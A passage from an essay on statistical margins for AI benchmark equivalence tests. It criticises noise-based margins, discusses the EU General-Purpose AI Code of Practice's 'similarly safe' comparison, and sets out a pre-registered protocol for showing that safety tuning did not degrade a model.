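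Noise is a poor basis for a margin because it doesn't show which differences matter. If training became twice as noisy, this rule would double the loss that counts as negligible, so careless experimenters would get the most lenient test. A safety-tuning recipe whose results varied by five points between runs could lose almost five points on average and still be called equivalent. Like a margin based on the range of scores, a noise-based margin changes with features of the experiment that users don't care about.

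Another flaw in the reasoning is that an average over many runs can reveal a difference smaller than the noise in a single run. Habbati and colleagues averaged over ten classes and three seeds, and their p-values, all below 0.001, imply that they would have found the methods equivalent even with a stricter margin of ±2.5 points. They also say that five points is smaller than any difference that would matter to an attacker, which would justify the margin if they had supported it with evidence. On the harder image collection, where the same measure varied too much for a clear answer, they kept the margin at five points and reported an inconclusive result.

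Noise should determine how many questions and training runs the evaluator needs. The margin should stay the same.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, can cause the same confusion. It reduces some of the assessment work for a model that is "similarly safe" to, or safer than, a reference model that has already been through the process. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. Higher scores count against the model because they can indicate dangerous capabilities, so the matching statistical test is a non-inferiority test that rules out a gain.

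The code gives no number for "negligible". If a developer reads "margin of error" as the width of the confidence interval, a shorter benchmark will produce a wider margin, so a poor evaluation will more easily make a model look similar to its reference. The developer should instead decide beforehand how large an increase in each score would be harmless, and require the whole confidence interval for the increase to lie below that limit.

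### A protocol to fix before tuning

Before safety tuning begins, a developer should write down the following decisions with a public date stamp. The figures are for a hypothetical developer who wants to claim that safety tuning has not made a model worse on four benchmarks.

1. *Comparison.* Name the exact checkpoint from just before safety tuning and say which tuned checkpoint will face it. State whether the claim is "not worse" or "unchanged", and whether it concerns this one checkpoint or the training recipe. A claim about the recipe needs several training runs, preferably at least five.

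2. *Benchmarks.* Choose tests that cover what customers use the model for, including at least one with long tasks. Leave out any test on which the reference model scores close to 100% or no better than guessing.

3. *Scoring.* Fix the prompts, token limits, temperature, number of answers per question and the rule for reading answers. Count refusals of harmless questions as wrong, and report their share separately.

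4. *Margins, with reasons.* The developer allows a loss of two points on any one benchmark, because that means one more failure in 50 tasks. The limit for the average of the four is one point, because the total budget is five points over five updates.

5. *Sample size.* Estimate the discordance from a pilot. If it is 10% and tuning has no real effect, about 2,900 questions per benchmark give at least an 80% chance that all four benchmarks and the average pass at the 5% level. A claim that the scores are unchanged needs about 3,400. If the developer expects a small loss, both figures have to be larger.

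6. *Control.* Prepare a weakened copy of the reference model that has lost about four points on each benchmark. With 2,900 questions, its whole 90% interval should lie below −2 points about 96% of the time on any one benchmark. If it doesn't, the developer should find out why before making any claim about the tuned model.

7. *Decision rule.* The model passes if the lower end of every 90% interval is above its limit. If a whole interval lies below the limit, the developer reports a loss. Any other result is inconclusive. Adding questions until the model passes would raise the error rate, and EMA warns that even changing the sample size partway through can do so. If the developer wants a second round of questions, the plan has to include it from the start, with a statistical method that allows for two looks at the data. Whatever the verdict, the developer publishes the intervals and the result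 for each question.
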